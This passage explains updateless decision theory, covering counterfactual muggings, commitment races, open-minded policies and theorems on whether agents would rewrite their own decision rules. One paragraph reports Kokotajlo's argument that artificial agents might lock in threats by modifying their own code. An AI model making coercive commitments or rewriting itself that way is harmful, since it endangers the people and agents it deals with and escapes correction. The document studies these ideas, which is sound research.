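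In some problems, the agent would have to choose before knowing very basic facts. Suppose a creator runs an agent only if they predict it will plant flowers. Planting them is bad for the agent, but not as bad as never existing. Once the agent knows that it exists, it has no reason to plant them. To adopt a policy of planting, it must choose before it has worked out that it exists, which is impossible if its starting information includes facts about itself.

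A commenter suggested letting a still earlier stage decide how to use the beliefs at f(n). With the square root rule, the prices after about 32 steps would then determine how the agent uses the prices after 1,000 steps to make its millionth decision. Another commenter replied that more stages give more protection against learning too much, but also give more control to a very early stage that may make silly choices. To know which information to ignore, an agent must either have thought about it already or have been lucky in its starting beliefs. On this view, no rule for f works in general, and we can only look for rules that suit the problems an agent is likely to meet.

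Another drawback is that an agent that selects one policy for a whole series of decisions can't reconsider its choice. Later thinking can affect its actions only in the ways the policy allows. Demski suggests that a good policy could copy any better one it finds, by looking up what the inductor expects the better policy to do, but the early stage may not have picked a policy that does this. He would prefer an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use without wanting to rewrite itself, and doubts that policy selection will provide one.

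### Which information should the policy use?

The answer can depend on how the predictor reasons. Demski and colleagues illustrate this with a counterfactual mugging in which the coin's bias is unknown and every bias is equally likely. The agent sees some practice tosses before the real one.

Suppose that after heads, the predictor considers only what the agent would have done after tails, given the practice tosses it actually saw. The agent should then use those tosses to estimate the bias. With the payments above, it should refuse only if the estimated chance of tails is above 100/101. If every practice toss lands tails, the estimate reaches that threshold after 99 tosses, so the agent should refuse after 100 or more.

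Suppose instead that the predictor pays with a probability equal to the agent's probability of paying, averaged over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen. The agent should then ignore the practice tosses and always pay. In both cases, the agent should use exactly the information that the predictor holds fixed when it considers the other outcome of the real toss. This rule helps an agent that knows how the predictor reasons, but the agent may not know this while it is still learning.

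Soto argues that no rule can avoid depending on the agent's beliefs. An agent that lets its actions depend on a piece of information can respond better to its situation, but others may be able to exploit its responses. It has to decide whether to use the information before it has thought the matter through. Agents with different starting beliefs will decide differently, and their policies may clash when they meet.

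Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that an updateless agent never has to avoid information, because it can learn anything and then respond as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agrees, and says he was caricaturing updateless agents when he described them as scared of learning. He still argues that the earlier self must decide which responses to allow, and that it may decide badly because it knows so little.

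Another commenter proposes that agents should update on computations but not on observations. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking, and it still pays when the predictor tosses an ordinary coin. It loses money when a digit of π replaces the coin, but the commenter thinks this is rare and accepts the loss. Soto replies that the line between computation and observation is not sharp, and that bargaining can create the same problem without any strange predictor. An agent that works out what its opponent will do may find that it has to give way, and wish it had committed before it knew.

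### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and ignore how their situation came about. These agents give in to credible threats, and they make threats whenever they expect others to give in. So they gain by committing before the others do. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. If one driver visibly throws out the steering wheel, the other has to swerve.

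Which agent counts as first here depends on what each knows about the other's commitments when it makes its own, not necessarily on which commits earlier in time. An agent that studies its opponent may discover a commitment it has to yield to, so it has a reason to commit before finding out.

We can illustrate the danger with payoffs from *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023). Each driver loses 10 in a crash, loses 1 by being the only one to swerve, and loses nothing by driving on while the other swerves. Suppose each driver thinks there is a 5% chance that the other has already committed to driving on, and that otherwise the other will predict its policy and respond to it. Committing to drive on then has an expected loss of 0.5, while a driver known to be willing to swerve will have to swerve and lose 1. Both drivers therefore commit, and they crash and lose 10 each.

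Kokotajlo also gives an example in which both sides mean to be fair. Two agents each commit to punishing anyone who demands more than a fair share, but one uses the Nash bargaining solution and the other the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Suppose the first agent can get any amount x from 0 to 1, and the second then gets 2(1 − x) or 1, whichever is smaller. The Nash solution gives the first agent 1/2 and the second 1, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives them 2/3 each. If each agent insists on the solution that favours it, the first demands 2/3 and the second demands 1, which they can't both have. Each sees the other as a bully, and they end up in a damaging fight.

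Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents may not foresee this and make better commitments, because the race pushes them to commit before they are wise enough to do so. They would all do better if everyone waited. He responds to the objection that serious threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people by arguing that artificial agents could make firmer commitments by changing their own code, and might care less about their reputations. His claims are tentative, and he is not certain that the problem is a big one.

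A later post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), argued that an agent could resist such pressure by not simulating its opponent until it had committed. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, and now claims only that the proposal might keep a small conflict between commitments from turning into a disaster.

### Policies that leave room for new possibilities

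An agent that commits early may not have thought of some possibilities that matter. Macé and colleagues propose that when it thinks of a new one, it should work out what prior it ought to have started with and follow the policy that is best by that revised prior. They call such an agent open-minded, whereas a closed-minded agent keeps to its original policy.

In one example, Alice plays Chicken against a predictor that foresees her policy and moves first. She commits to driving straight no matter what, expecting the predictor to swerve. The predictor drives straight too, and only then does Alice consider that it might be "crazy", meaning that it drives straight whatever her policy is. She might now decide that she should have given this possibility a probability of 1/2 from the start.

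| Alice's policy | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always drive on | 0 | −10 | −5 |
| Swerve if the predictor drives on | −1 | −1 | −1 |

By her revised prior, she should have planned to swerve, because swerving is the better plan whenever the probability of a crazy predictor is above 1/10. But a normal predictor can exploit this. If it foresees that its driving on will make her think of crazy predictors and swerve, it will drive on, and she will lose 1 instead of nothing.

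Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always follow the policy that is best by its revised prior and also be safe from this kind of manipulation. They prefer following the best policy, because otherwise the agent would ignore a possibility it now takes seriously. In the discussion of *Open-minded updatelessness*, a commenter objected that any way of revoking a commitment gives up value. Macé and colleagues replied that Alice gives up no expected value in the relevant sense, since she now thinks her original commitment was a mistake. They leave open when an open-minded agent would want to make itself closed-minded, for example because others find a fixed policy easier to predict.

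*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* gives another reason not to trust early beliefs forever. Suppose the coin has landed tails, and the predictor asks for another $100 every week because of that same toss. If the coin had landed heads, it would have paid $10,000 every week. Before the toss, agreeing to pay had an expected value of $4,950 a week, so an updateless agent keeps paying forever. After two years it has paid more than $10,000 for the sake of an outcome that didn't happen. Demski expects many people to feel foolish by then, especially if the coin was a digit of π.

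An updateless agent may also fail to act sensibly in the world it lives in. Suppose its prior gives a 50% chance to a world of lizards who reward agents for refusing counterfactual muggings. If the lizards offer more than $4,950, the agent will refuse even after it learns that it is on Earth. A far less likely world can have the same effect if its rewards are large enough, such as $5 billion at a probability of one in a million.

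Demski suggests that an agent should eventually take every fact into account, but with a delay. It would choose using its prior updated only on what it had learned up to some earlier time, and that time would keep advancing. Such an agent would eventually stop paying for the old toss. But if the delay was long enough, it could still pay when the predictor used a new coin each week. He doesn't claim that every rational agent must meet this requirement, and he leaves open whether some broad prior would let an ordinary updateless agent learn just as well.

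An imagined critic in the post objects that if an agent will update later, it has a reason to rewrite itself now to prevent that. Demski replies that an agent with a broad prior may well rewrite itself out of ignorance anyway. He also says he knew of no theorem showing that UDT agents would leave themselves unchanged.

### Would an updateless agent keep its decision rule?

Demski and colleagues prove theorems of this kind in *Understanding Trust*, published seven months later. One concerns UDT 1.1, which uses the prior to choose a whole policy at once. It assumes fairness, meaning that an agent's utility depends on its outward behaviour and not on whether it modified itself to behave that way. Any policy that involves self-modification then has an equally good counterpart that behaves the same way without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find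 this result unsatisfying because the agent makes all its decisions in advance, so it never has to trust a later decision that it can't yet foresee.

UDT 1.0 is more realistic in this respect. It also uses the prior, but it chooses an action only for the observation it has just made, so its choices can clash. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button on two occasions, with no memory of the first when it reaches the second. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing otherwise. If it is told that this is the second occasion and thinks it more than 2/3 likely that it pressed red on the first, it presses red again.

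A theorem for UDT 1.0 therefore has to rule out such clashes. The simplest version assumes that whenever a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each action in that policy also looks at least as good. The paper describes this as little more than assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good. A more detailed version lets the agent reason about its decision rule without knowing which actions the rule will produce, but each self-modification may change only one later response. The agent must also know in advance how good its best option will be, which the paper compares to knowing the value of your next chess move before you have found it. An appendix proves a variant with slightly different assumptions.

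Demski and colleagues call all these results mathematical sketches. The theorems also assume a prior that the agent can sensibly use throughout, which an agent with unfinished computations doesn't have. For such an agent, the paper offers only proposals and conjectures. One difficulty is that the agent's observations would have to include its own changing beliefs, and a full description of those beliefs is far too long for a logical inductor to have assigned it a probability in advance. Sam Eisenstat's unpublished construction, described in an appendix, assigns probabilities to these descriptions so that each day's new beliefs count as a Bayesian update. But it still allows the agent to be certain that its beliefs will never change, so Demski and colleagues consider it incomplete. They conjecture that further consistency requirements would make a version of UDT 1.0 work for agents with limited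 computation.
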